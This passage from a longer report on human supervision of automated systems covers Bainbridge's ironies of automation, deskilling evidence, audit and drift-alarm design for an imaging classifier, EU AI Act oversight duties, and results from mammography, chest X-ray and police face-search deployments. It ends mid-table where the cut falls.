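*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic explanation of why supervision gets harder as automation improves. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist, was writing mainly about process plants, where operators control a continuous industrial process. Designers often automate these plants because they think the operators are unreliable. But designers make mistakes too, and they leave the operators whatever tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. Those tasks are mostly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

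When an operator has to take over, something has probably gone wrong, so the operator may need to take unusual actions. This requires more skill and a lighter workload than average, but automation tends to produce the opposite. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, but starts to overcorrect without practice. It then becomes hard to tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault in the plant or from the operator's actions.

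Knowledge fades too, because people most easily recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute for this practice. Operators called in suddenly also lack a picture of the plant's current state. Bainbridge mentions that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process.

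Bainbridge also noted in 1983 that the people supervising automated plants still relied on skills they had gained by running the plants by hand, and that their successors could not be expected to have those skills. The imaging unit could face the same problem. Its present analysts learned from thousands of ordinary images, but a recruit who joins after the classifier is introduced may see mainly doubtful ones.

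The organisation installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to monitor it. If the computer weighs more information than a person can, and faster, the person can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge calls this monitoring an impossible task. Monitoring a classifier is less hopeless, because an analyst who can't follow its calculation can still compare a sample of its answers with the truth afterwards.

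Bainbridge's remedies include alarms for rare events and alarms that monitor other alarms. She wants automatic systems to fail obviously, since a controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until nobody can correct it. She also recommends that operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift or, failing that, practise on a simulator. The most successful systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice from real failures.

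Losing track of the current situation matters less for the unit's analysts than for operators controlling a chemical reaction, because analysts can examine images later, while operators must respond to the reaction as it happens. Losing practice matters just as much for the analysts as for the operators.

### How long people can watch for rare events

Bainbridge also wrote that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. She based this on Norman Mackworth's research from the 1940s. In his best-known experiment, people spent two hours watching a pointer move round a blank clock face in equal steps, and pressed a key when it made a double step. They missed about one double step in six during the first half-hour and about one in four after that.

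Those results don't quite support the word "impossible", because the watchers still caught about three quarters of the signals. But the decline came early and would be serious in any job where a single miss matters.

Analysts reading images work at their own pace and give an answer for every image, unlike the people who watched Mackworth's clock. A supervisor watching a screen of classifier statistics is much more like those watchers. Asking that supervisor to keep a log won't help much because, as Bainbridge points out, people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

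Evidence from driving is less consistent. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, report that some earlier studies found drivers looked away from the road much more often when the car was partly driving itself, but others did not. How far attention declines probably depends on what else the person has to do. A unit can avoid relying on long periods of monitoring by giving its supervisors short, regular tasks that require a judgement about an actual image.

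### Does more automation make failures harder to handle?

Bainbridge's argument predicts the trade-off that Wickens used to defend levels of automation, in which more automation improves routine performance but worsens performance when the automation fails. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this the *lumberjack effect*, because the higher the tree, the harder it falls. "DOA" stands for *degree of automation*, which rises when software does more within a stage of the work or takes over later stages.

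Their main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis led by Linda Onnasch, which covered 18 experiments. Few experiments reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the systems within each experiment from least to most automated and calculated how closely performance followed that order. A correlation of +1 would mean that performance always improved with more automation, and −1 that it always got worse.

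| Measure | Experiments | Average rank correlation with degree of automation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after people had to take over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The results fit the lumberjack effect but show only its direction, because a rank correlation of −0.34 doesn't measure how many more faults people missed. The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments. The results for situation awareness conflicted, and it improved in two experiments.

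Onnasch and her colleagues also looked separately at six experiments that compared software for analysing a situation with software that also chose an action. The correlations here were stronger, at +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for recovery. This is the best-known result of the meta-analysis, and designers cite it as a reason to leave decisions to people. Judging by the published table, however, only two of the six measured recovery, and both came from the same research group.

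### The dispute over realistic work

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who had already doubted that stage models fit complex work, tested for the lumberjack effect in professionals in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). Eight licensed crews ran realistic test procedures in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. They used a computerised procedure system, once by hand and once at each of three degrees of automation. Situation awareness rose with more automation, the opposite of the prediction, and the expected effects on workload and on how crews handled failures didn't appear.

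Wickens and his co-authors raised five objections:

- The procedure system never failed. A valve in the plant did, and software that helps people manage plant faults could easily make them better at it.
- The measure of awareness asked crews which readings were important. Someone can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open.
- The crews themselves reported feeling more out of touch at higher degrees of automation, and Jamieson and Skraaning gave this little weight.
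- Eight crews may be too few to reveal a difference in how they handled failures.
- The experiment didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't show a trade-off between routine work and failures.

In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each point and still concluded that designers lack evidence for the effect in complex work. Wickens and his co-authors consider the question open.

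The small sample is the most damaging objection, since finding no difference among eight crews is weak evidence that none exists. All four scenarios also involved a valve that stayed open, so after the first, the crews had reason to expect the fault. But the critics' evidence is also limited, because it comes mostly from students doing simplified tasks.

The objection about the valve matters less for some failures than for others. If a software update causes the classifier to label positive images negative, the automation itself has failed, as the lumberjack effect requires, and the meta-analysis is more relevant. If a scanner produces faint images and the classifier processes them as designed, the problem resembles the valve failure, and the plant experiment is more relevant.

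Pak (2026), in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*, argues that researchers have established these effects only in trained operators working in bounded domains, and that nobody yet knows whether they persist, intensify or change with generative AI. The participants' training was often just practice for the experiment, so generalising from them to working professionals is even riskier.

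The imaging unit can test its analysts' skills without waiting for researchers to agree. It can switch the classifier off for a morning, give analysts a mix of past images with known answers, and compare their results with those from before it began using the classifier. The unit can also make failures easier to understand. In slides on NASA's training site, Wickens proposes *transparency*, showing people what the automation is doing, as a way to reduce the harm when it fails.

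### Skill loss in colonoscopy

Most evidence on fading skills comes from laboratories or cockpits, but *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers doctors in ordinary practice. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspicious areas on the screen. The study measured how well doctors who regularly used such software performed without it.

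*Augmentation or erosion?* compared unassisted colonoscopies at four Polish centres in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. Nineteen experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The drop of 6.0 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance is unlikely to explain it, although the true drop could be quite small.

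The study was observational, and the two periods may have differed in other ways, such as the mix of patients or the time of year. Reiss reports in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors' tumor detection skills, study finds* that once AI was in routine use, the centres chose at random which patients had it. This makes it less likely that doctors saved the software for difficult patients, but it doesn't make the patients in the two periods comparable.

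Even if the software caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Three months is a short time for an experienced doctor to forget what an adenoma looks like. They may instead have grown used to waiting for the software to mark the screen, and searched less actively without it. If so, they would need to change a habit, which is easier than retraining.

Other results are more encouraging. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls the study's results a reassuring signal. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors trained with the software later did better on quality measures than doctors trained conventionally. That comparison used existing records and covered only six doctors. It also doesn't contradict the Polish study, since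 software could help beginners learn what to look for and still make experienced doctors less attentive. Evidence on whether doctors improve or lose skill over time is scarce, according to *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*.

The imaging unit should therefore measure its analysts' unaided accuracy regularly, but it will need time to detect a decline. Even a test with 200 positive images has a margin of error of about five percentage points either way, so a fall of six points, as large as the one in Poland, would barely exceed it.

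### Supervising cases that nobody reviews

The classifier's mistakes on high-scoring images come to light by themselves, because every flagged patient has further tests. About 10 of the 100 flags a month are false alarms. If 20 or more were, which would happen by chance in about one month in 500, the unit should investigate. A patient whom the classifier wrongly clears has no further tests, so the unit has to look for those mistakes deliberately:

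1. *Audit at random.* Each month, draw a random sample of cleared images and have analysts read them without seeing the score.
2. *Seed test cases.* Add images with known answers, to measure how many positives the auditors themselves miss.
3. *Set drift alarms.* Have software watch for changes in the images and the scores, and warn a named person when they leave their normal range.
4. *Write a withdrawal rule.* Decide in advance which results end the classifier's authority to clear images, who acts on them, and what happens to the images that arrive meanwhile.

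Auditors who know that almost every image in a pile is negative may stop searching properly. The unit can mix the cleared images with the 1,900 middle-scoring ones that analysts read anyway, and hide the scores until the analyst has recorded an opinion. About 4% of the combined pile would be positive, compared with 0.05% of the cleared images alone.

Bainbridge warned against a practice similar to seeding. She thought operators would stop trusting a computer that was made to fail more often, although making rare events more frequent is a common suggestion for overcoming lapses of attention. She cites a 1980 study in which a computer aid worsened performance because operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work. The unit can avoid the loss of trust by telling analysts afterwards which images were tests, so they don't count them as the classifier's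 real errors. Airport security services similarly insert pictures of weapons into X-rays of real bags and then tell the screener that the pictures were tests.

The test images should be positives that the classifier scored low, because the audit is meant to find these. Analysts may find them harder than other positives. The unit will have few of its own and may have to borrow some from other hospitals.

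Drift alarms work faster than audits because they don't need a diagnosis. In a normal week the unit receives about 2,300 images, and about 460 get a middle or high score. That number would almost never fall below 400 or rise above 520 by chance, so a count outside this range suggests that the images or the software have changed. The alarm should also run separately for each scanner and track simple image properties such as brightness.

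But a count can stay normal while the classifier gets worse. If 20 positives a month moved from the middle band to the low band and nothing else changed, the weekly count would fall by about five. No reasonably set alarm would go off for a drop that small, and only an audit could find the problem. The alarms also need testing, for example by feeding artificially dimmed images to a copy of the system.

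### The size of the audit

Normally, about 0.05% of the cleared images (4 in 8,000) are positive. Suppose the unit wants a 95% chance of finding at least one positive if that rate rises tenfold to 0.5% (40 in 8,000).

If the auditor spots every positive, each randomly chosen image has a 0.5% chance of producing a find. The chance of finding nothing in n images is 0.995^n, which drops below 5% at 598 images. With a sensitivity of 85%, the chance of a find per image falls to 0.425%, and the audit needs 704 images. If auditors spotted only half of the positives that the classifier had scored low, the audit would need 1,197 images. The unit therefore has to measure its auditors' sensitivity with test cases before it can trust its sample size.

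Analysts can read 704 images in 22 working days by reading 32 a day. Each day's reading is short enough to avoid a long watch, and it gives analysts the practice on ordinary images that they would otherwise lose. Spreading the sample out also gives an earlier warning. At the higher rate, analysts would make the first find after about seven working days on average.

Auditors with a specificity of 98% would also raise false alarms on about 14 negative images a month, so a flagged image should count as a find only after further tests confirm it. At the unit's prices, the auditors' reading and the false alarms cost about 774 a month, or 8% of what the unit saves by not having analysts read everything.

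A confirmed find doesn't prove that the rate has risen. At the normal rate, the audit finds at least one positive in about 26% of months. If the unit withdrew the classifier's authority after every find, it would do so about three times a year even when the rate hadn't risen. It could instead require two finds in one sample before withdrawing authority, or read a second sample of 704 after a find.

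| Withdraw authority after | Chance in a month at the normal 0.05% | Chance in a month at 0.5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One find | 26% | 95% |
| Two finds in the same sample | 4% | 80% |
| One find, then at least one more in a second sample | 7% | 90% |

The last rule is a reasonable compromise. It adds about 180 images to an average normal month, and it would wrongly withdraw authority about once every 15 months.

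A month in which the audit finds nothing is also weak evidence that there is no problem. If the rate doubled to 0.1%, the audit would still find nothing in 55% of months. The unit could enlarge the sample or combine several months of results, but both take time.

Choosing where to look can help more than reading more images. Suppose a new scanner causes 20 extra positives a month to get low scores. A random sample of 704 cleared images would find at least one of them 83% of the time. If only 800 of the cleared images came from that scanner, including all 20 positives, a sample of 140 of those 800 would find at least one 95% of the time. The unit should therefore take extra samples from anything new and keep the general sample for unexpected problems.

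Once the unit withdraws the classifier's authority, it has to deal with 8,000 images a month that its analysts have no time to read. Bainbridge distinguishes processes that an organisation can shut down simply and cheaply, where shutdown can be automatic, from those that someone has to keep stable, such as flying an aircraft. The unit's work is closer to the first kind, because the software can hold back all-clear letters as soon as an alarm sounds. Patients wait longer, but nobody has to react within seconds. If only one scanner is at fault, the unit can hold back just that scanner's letters. It should also reread the images that the classifier has cleared since the last satisfactory audit.

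The unit should restore the classifier's authority only after someone has found and corrected the cause and a fresh sample of 704 has produced no finds. If the rate were still 0.5%, a sample of that size would produce no finds only 5% of the time.

### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act deals with human oversight of systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The amount of oversight depends on the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

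- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure

Article 26 also requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them in that role.

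A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as software that picks out a face in a crowd and searches for it in a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this requirement as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, the fields most likely to use such software.

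Having two people check each match separately can reduce errors. If each person wrongly confirms 10% of false matches and their errors are independent, 1% of false matches get through. If the second person sees the first decision and always agrees with it, 10% get through, the same as with one check. Two people who work separately can still both be fooled by a close resemblance, so the real figure is probably between 1% and 10%.

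None of these duties applies yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law moved the start of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, including remote biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The later date would normally apply to an imaging classifier sold as a medical device.

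Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system, but it does not specify how many errors they must catch. Awareness of automation bias is the weakest item on its list, since people can know about the bias and still have it. A unit that kept records of its audits and test cases would have better evidence of effective oversight than one that kept only training certificates.

The Act also doesn't require a person to approve every output, so it doesn't rule out the unit's audited all-clears. Data-protection law might rule them out, because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone, with tighter limits for health data. A European unit would need legal advice before letting a classifier clear patients alone.

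### Responsibility without time or information

Suppose the unit's manager responds to that advice by asking an analyst to approve all 8,000 all-clears and setting aside an hour a day for it, which leaves about ten seconds per image. One of the patients turns out to have cancer, and the record shows that the analyst approved the all-clear.

Philosophers traditionally hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and knew, or should have known, what they were doing. The analyst meets neither condition, because ten seconds isn't enough to search the image and the analyst had no reason to suspect from the low score that this patient was different. Irons and colleagues take a similar view based on research on work design. They think people should control the decisions they are held responsible for, especially when the stakes are high.

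The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a *moral crumple zone*. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, a nominal supervisor absorbs the blame for a failure and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Luo, Hao and colleagues (2026) write in *Applications of human-machine collaborative decision-making* that this situation arises when a machine's recommendation in effect determines the outcome while a person nominally approves it, and that responsibility becomes contested once something goes wrong. They also warn that supervision can decline into passive acceptance when people can't see how the machine reached its result.

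One argument for blaming the analyst anyway is that they accepted the role. Patients take a professional signature to mean that someone has checked, and an analyst who can't check properly shouldn't sign. This argument has some force if the analyst could have refused, or could have reported the problem and didn't. It is much weaker if they would have lost their job for refusing, or if they complained and the manager changed nothing.

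Another argument is that somebody must answer for the mistake, and software can't. Luo and colleagues write that in high-stakes work such as medicine, people must keep the final authority because nobody can delegate accountability for irreversible consequences. But the person who answers need not be the analyst. The manager decided how much time to allow for approvals and could have foreseen the result. The supplier may have known that the classifier did badly on certain images.

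The supplier's figures don't fully excuse the manager either. Blanchard and Taddeo (2023), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence for Intelligence Analysis*, cite a House of Lords committee that found sellers of predictive systems exaggerating what their products could do. The committee added that even properly tested accuracy figures may not hold once a system is in use. A manager who never tested the classifier on the unit's own images is partly responsible for what it missed.

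Blaming an analyst is fair if they had the means to do the job but didn't do it. An example is an analyst who had three minutes for each image, but whose computer log showed that they approved 200 without opening them. In less clear cases, it can be reasonable to expect an analyst to explain what they did without blaming them for the result. The hospital may owe the patient compensation even if no individual deserves blame.

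Bainbridge described monitoring without real skill as one of the worst kinds of job, because it is very boring and carries great responsibility but gives people no chance to acquire or keep the abilities they need. An organisation that wants to hold a supervisor responsible should first write down how much time they have for each case, what information they see and what they can stop. It should also let the supervisor report in writing that the time or information is inadequate. If whoever receives the report changes nothing, they become responsible for what the supervisor couldn't have caught from then on.

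## Results from breast screening, chest X-rays and police face searches

Breast screening has the best evidence from real patients on dividing work between people and software. Even there, *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a meta-analysis from September 2026, found only one randomised trial in which AI increased the number of cancers detected.

### The Swedish trial

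That trial is MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), which recruited women at four sites in southwest Sweden from April 2021 to December 2022. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports on 105,915 women. The researchers randomly assigned about half to standard reading by two radiologists and the rest to reading with AI.

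In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, so the software never cleared a woman by itself. The scale should have put about a tenth of examinations at each score, but only 7.2% scored 10.

Radiologists saw the score before they read the images. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but it hid the marks at first, and radiologists were told to turn them on only at the end of their reading. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) reports that the second radiologist could see the first one's assessment. This was normal practice in the region and applied to both groups, so even the standard double readings weren't independent.

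The researchers showed radiologists the score first so that it would influence their judgment. Radiologists who know that cancer is rare among low-scoring cases should raise fewer false alarms there, and knowing that it is common among high-scoring cases should help them miss fewer cancers. This reasoning is sound as long as radiologists don't then count the score a second time.

Radiologists decided whether to *recall* a woman (invite her back for further tests). They could also send a difficult case to a meeting where two radiologists decided together. For roughly the riskiest 1% of examinations, they had instructions to recall the woman unless the software's finding was obviously a false alarm. They recalled only 38.9% of these women, so they were willing to overrule the software.

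The last three rows of this table come from the trial's final analysis, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers detected | 338 | 262 |
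| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group made 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. The time saved could be more or less than 44%, because that figure is based on the number of readings.

The trial changed the number of readers, what they knew about the risk, and whether they saw marks all at once, so it can't show which change led radiologists to find the extra cancers. A hospital that adopted only single reading, without the marks, couldn't expect the same result. All the women had their mammograms on one manufacturer's machines. The same sixteen radiologists read for both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which group to read.

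### Why interval cancers test the division better

An *interval cancer* is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. About 30% of cancers in screened women are interval cancers, according to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, and they tend to be aggressive.

A detection rate includes only the cancers that a service finds. It can rise because the service finds dangerous cancers earlier, or because it finds slow-growing ones that would never have caused harm. If single reading in MASAI had missed dangerous cancers while the software's marks drew attention to harmless ones, the detection rate could still have risen, and the missed cancers would have appeared later as interval cancers.

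This doesn't seem to have happened. The rates in the table correspond to about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the standard group. The researchers set out to show that the rate with AI was at most 20% higher than without it. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the result met this criterion, with the upper limit just below 1.20. Chance could easily explain a 12% difference, so the result doesn't show that AI reduced interval cancers.

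Even perfect reading wouldn't eliminate interval cancers, since some grow very quickly and others don't show up on a mammogram. Lång and colleagues cite studies that re-examined earlier mammograms and found highly suspicious signs in about 20% to 30% of cases. At that rate, perfect reading would have caught about 19 to 28 of the 93 interval cancers in the standard group.

The AI group had 76 more detected cancers but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the remaining 65 or so would probably have been found at the next screening, and others might never have caused symptoms. The trial hasn't shown how many there were of each. Each group had only three low-grade cases of ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that hasn't spread into the surrounding tissue and may never do so. This is mildly reassuring, but *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that none of the trial's three analyses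 measured deaths from breast cancer or the diagnosis of harmless cancers.

### The German study

PRAIM, the study of AI in Germany's screening programme, was much larger but wasn't randomised. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* covers 461,818 women screened by 119 radiologists at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read each examination, and each could choose whether to use a viewer with AI. An examination belonged to the AI group if at least one of them did.

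The software tagged about 57% of examinations as normal, and radiologists who used the AI viewer could see the tag in their worklist. It also had a "safety net" for examinations that it rated highly suspicious. The radiologist first read these without further help. An alert showing the suspicious area appeared only if the radiologist judged the examination unsuspicious, and the radiologist then had to accept or reject the suggestion.

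Among the 260,739 women in the AI group, the software rated 3,959 examinations as highly suspicious and showed an alert for 2,233. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the alerts. Of these, 541 led to recalls and 204 to breast cancer diagnoses, about 12% of all the cancers found in the group.

The paper's claim that radiologists would otherwise have missed those 204 cancers is probably too strong, because a second radiologist also read each examination and may have flagged some of them. It is also unclear how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct, since most of those women would have had no further tests unless the other radiologist suspected cancer.

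After statistical adjustment, screening detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, or 17.6% more with AI. The recall rate was slightly lower with AI, at 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3.

The adjustment matters a great deal because some radiologists used the AI viewer for examinations tagged normal, then switched to their old software for the rest. The old software had features the new viewer lacked, such as enlarging all four images at once. This switching gave the control group more than its share of suspicious examinations. The researchers corrected for this by giving most weight to examinations that had a similar chance of ending up in either group, based on who read them and whether the AI had tagged them normal.

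Before the correction, the AI group had 44.5 recalls per 1,000, compared with 38.4 in the control group. The claim that AI didn't increase recalls therefore depends on the statistical model. The researchers checked the model in several ways and got similar results each time, but a randomised trial such as MASAI doesn't need this correction. Vara, which makes the software, employs some of the researchers.

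### Leaving low-risk mammograms unread

Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers among the 154,891 examinations that the software had tagged normal. They may have missed others, because they spent a median of 16 seconds on these examinations, compared with 30 seconds on those without a tag or an alert. The 2025 paper doesn't include interval cancers, which take two to three years of follow-up to identify.

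The researchers also calculated that if nobody had read the examinations tagged normal, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group and recalls 15% lower. The imaging unit's rule for low scores relies on the classifier in a similar way, but the German calculation includes only the cancers that somebody found.

A Spanish trial has since tried the idea by leaving low-risk mammograms unread. France's Institut national du cancer summarises the results, which were published in 2026. Radiologists' workload fell by 63.6%, and detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. But recalls rose by 14.8%, too much to pass the trial's test, although the German calculation had predicted a fall. A service that wants to stop reading low-risk images therefore can't rely on another service's forecast to predict its own recalls.

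### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

Some software goes further and issues the report itself on any chest X-ray it classifies as normal, referring the others to a radiologist. In *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) propose a version for the UK that would still let the doctor who requested the X-ray ask for a radiologist's opinion. They propose it because of a shortage of radiologists, which has left an estimated 330,000 X-rays in the UK waiting more than 30 days for a report.

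*Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies of such systems. Only two were prospective, and most of the others ran software on old images to see what it would have done. This table shows seven of the studies, with percentages calculated from the review's counts.

| Where the images came from | Images | Share cleared | Abnormal images cleared | Share of all abnormal images |
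| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Screening in Moscow | 575,549 | 54.8% | 290 | 0.1% |
| Visa applicants in the United Arab Emirates | 1,309,443 | 71.5% | 749 | 3.8% |
| General population in India | 1,012,851 | 99.8% | 1,011 | 33.3% |
| An English hospital trust | 993 | 39.3% | 3 | 0.6% |
| Hospitals in Denmark | 1,529 | 8.5% | 10 | 0.9% |
| Hospitals in the Netherlands | 1,670 | 53.0% | 18 | 8.0% |
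| A hospital in Singapore | 20,944 | 28.6% | 299 | 2.4% |

The review itself gives the Danish share as 28.0%, but that figure is the software's specificity. It cleared only 130 of the 1,529 images.

The Indian system cleared a third of the abnormal images. Even so, only 0.1% of the images it cleared were abnormal, because abnormal images made up only 0.3% of the total.

Two figures in the Moscow result, which looks like the best of the seven, are odd. About 45% of the images from a screening population were abnormal, and the software raised no false alarms on 315,201 normal ones. The study, or the review's reconstruction of its counts, may have classed as abnormal every image that the software referred, which could explain both figures. Vasilev led both the Moscow study and the review, which concludes that these systems are ready for clinical practice. The evidence would be stronger if another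 team had repeated the result.

The share of images that software can clear also depends on what counts as normal. Most commercial systems look for particular abnormalities, according to *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload*, the Dutch study in the table. Clearing an image, however, means ruling out every abnormality that matters. Nash and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether old, harmless changes count as normal, and that an X-ray that is normal for an elderly patient with lung disease may not be for a young, healthy one. They want the profession or regulators to agree on a definition before anyone uses the software on patients.

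Patients with a normal image may also need further tests. A lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, for example, may need a CT scan even if the X-ray looks clear. A radiologist can recommend the scan after reading the patient's history in the imaging request, but software that analyses only the image lacks that information.

### Rules for autonomous X-ray reports in 2026

Oxipit, a medical software company, holds the first European CE mark for software that reports chest X-rays without a radiologist when it finds no abnormality. The mark allows the company to sell the software for this use, but hospitals also have to follow national law. Nash and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that UK radiation regulations prohibited autonomous reports because a human had to be the final signatory.

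Professional bodies have been cautious. In 2020 the American College of Radiology and the Radiological Society of North America told the US regulator that it probably could not assure the safety of autonomous AI without more rigorous testing and surveillance. The president of the UK's Royal College of Radiologists has since urged the country to "urgently embrace" AI, but using AI to help radiologists is very different from letting it report alone. Nash and colleagues want the Royal College and the College of Radiographers to work out the conditions for autonomous reporting with regulators, companies and patients. They propose that the software should at least meet the Royal College's accuracy standards for people who report chest X-rays.

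The law also hasn't settled who is responsible for a missed finding. Instructions for existing software usually make the health professional who uses it responsible for the decision, which makes little sense if no professional sees the image. Some people would hold the manufacturer responsible and others the hospital. Until the law settles this, a hospital could set out who is responsible in the purchase contract, but that wouldn't limit what a patient could claim.

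### How a police face search works

A police face search usually has three stages. Software compares a photograph of an unknown person, often a still from a security camera, with a database and returns a list of the most similar faces. An examiner compares these candidates with the original photograph and may send one to the investigator as a lead. The investigator is then supposed to look for independent evidence.

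The face search software sends the examiner a list of possible matches for every search, whereas the screening systems refer only difficult cases. If the culprit isn't in the database, everyone on the list is innocent. Larger databases also tend to produce more false matches. If an algorithm wrongly matched only one pair of faces in a million, a search of 49 million photographs would produce about 49 false matches.

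*Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018) tested how well people and algorithms could judge whether the two photographs in each of 20 difficult pairs showed the same person. The median AUC, on which 1.0 is a perfect score, was 0.93 for 57 trained face examiners and 0.68 for students. The best algorithm scored 0.96. When the researchers combined one examiner's ratings with that algorithm's, the median AUC rose to 1.0.

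That result gives only limited support for police practice. The examiners had three months to finish and judged one pair at a time, and a formula combined their ratings with the algorithm's. In a real search, the examiner reviews a list for which the software has already picked out the strangers who look most like the culprit. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (David White and colleagues, 2015), an Australian study, tested people on lists of this kind. Passport officers who used such software at work made errors on about half the lists of adult faces. Specialist examiners did about 20 percentage points better but still made many errors.

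Algorithms have improved since then, but their output can still influence the examiner. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, 149 people acted as examiners and compared a culprit's face with those of three candidates. The researchers assigned confidence scores to the candidates at random, and participants thought the candidate with the high score looked most like the culprit. In another task, the researchers randomly chose one candidate to describe as having a record of similar crimes, and participants misidentified that candidate as the culprit most often. The participants weren't professional examiners, who might resist such information better.

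### The arrest of Robert Williams

In October 2018 a man stole five watches from a shop in Detroit. In January 2020 police arrested Robert Williams for it outside his home, in front of his wife and daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. He was innocent. The New York Times described the case in June 2020, and it shows how each handover can add apparent certainty without adding evidence:

1. *From the shop to the police.* An investigator for the shop's security contractor reviewed the camera footage and gave the police a copy. She hadn't seen the theft herself.
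2. *From the software to the examiner.* In March 2019 an examiner at the Michigan State Police searched a database of 49 million photographs with a still from the footage. The candidates included a driving licence photograph of Williams.
3. *From the examiner to the detective.* The examiner sent Williams's photograph to Detroit as a lead. The report warned in capital letters that it was not a positive identification and did not justify an arrest.
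4. *From the detective to a witness.* Detroit police put the photograph in a line-up of six and showed it to the contractor's investigator, who picked out Williams.
5. *From the police to the court.* The police used her identification to obtain an arrest warrant.

The line-up was not independent confirmation, because the software had selected Williams for his resemblance to the man in the footage, and the witness then compared him with the same footage. If the resemblance led the software to a false match and misled the examiner, it was likely to mislead the witness too, so the police in effect counted one piece of evidence three times.

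The examiner's warning was correct, but the examiner couldn't stop the detective from treating the lead as an identification, and nobody had to show the court any evidence beyond the footage. Police could have asked where Williams was at the time of the theft before they arrested him.

Williams is Black, and the choice of algorithm may have mattered. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that many algorithms falsely matched Black and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. This finding doesn't prove that a higher error rate led to his arrest, since people also misidentify strangers.

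In September 2019, after the search but before the arrest, Detroit limited face searches to violent crimes and home invasions. The new rules didn't address the line-up. In February 2023, after another face search followed by a line-up, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she had nothing to do with.

Under a June 2024 settlement between Williams and the city, Detroit police may no longer arrest someone based only on a face search, or on a face search followed directly by a line-up. They also need independent and reliable evidence linking that person to the crime. The city agreed to train officers in the technology's risks and to review cases since 2017 in which police had used a face search to obtain a warrant. The settlement does not bind other police forces.

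### Feedback, images and the people who bear the errors

The three services differ in ways that affect how much work each can safely give to software.

| | When the truth emerges | How stable the images are | Who bears an error |
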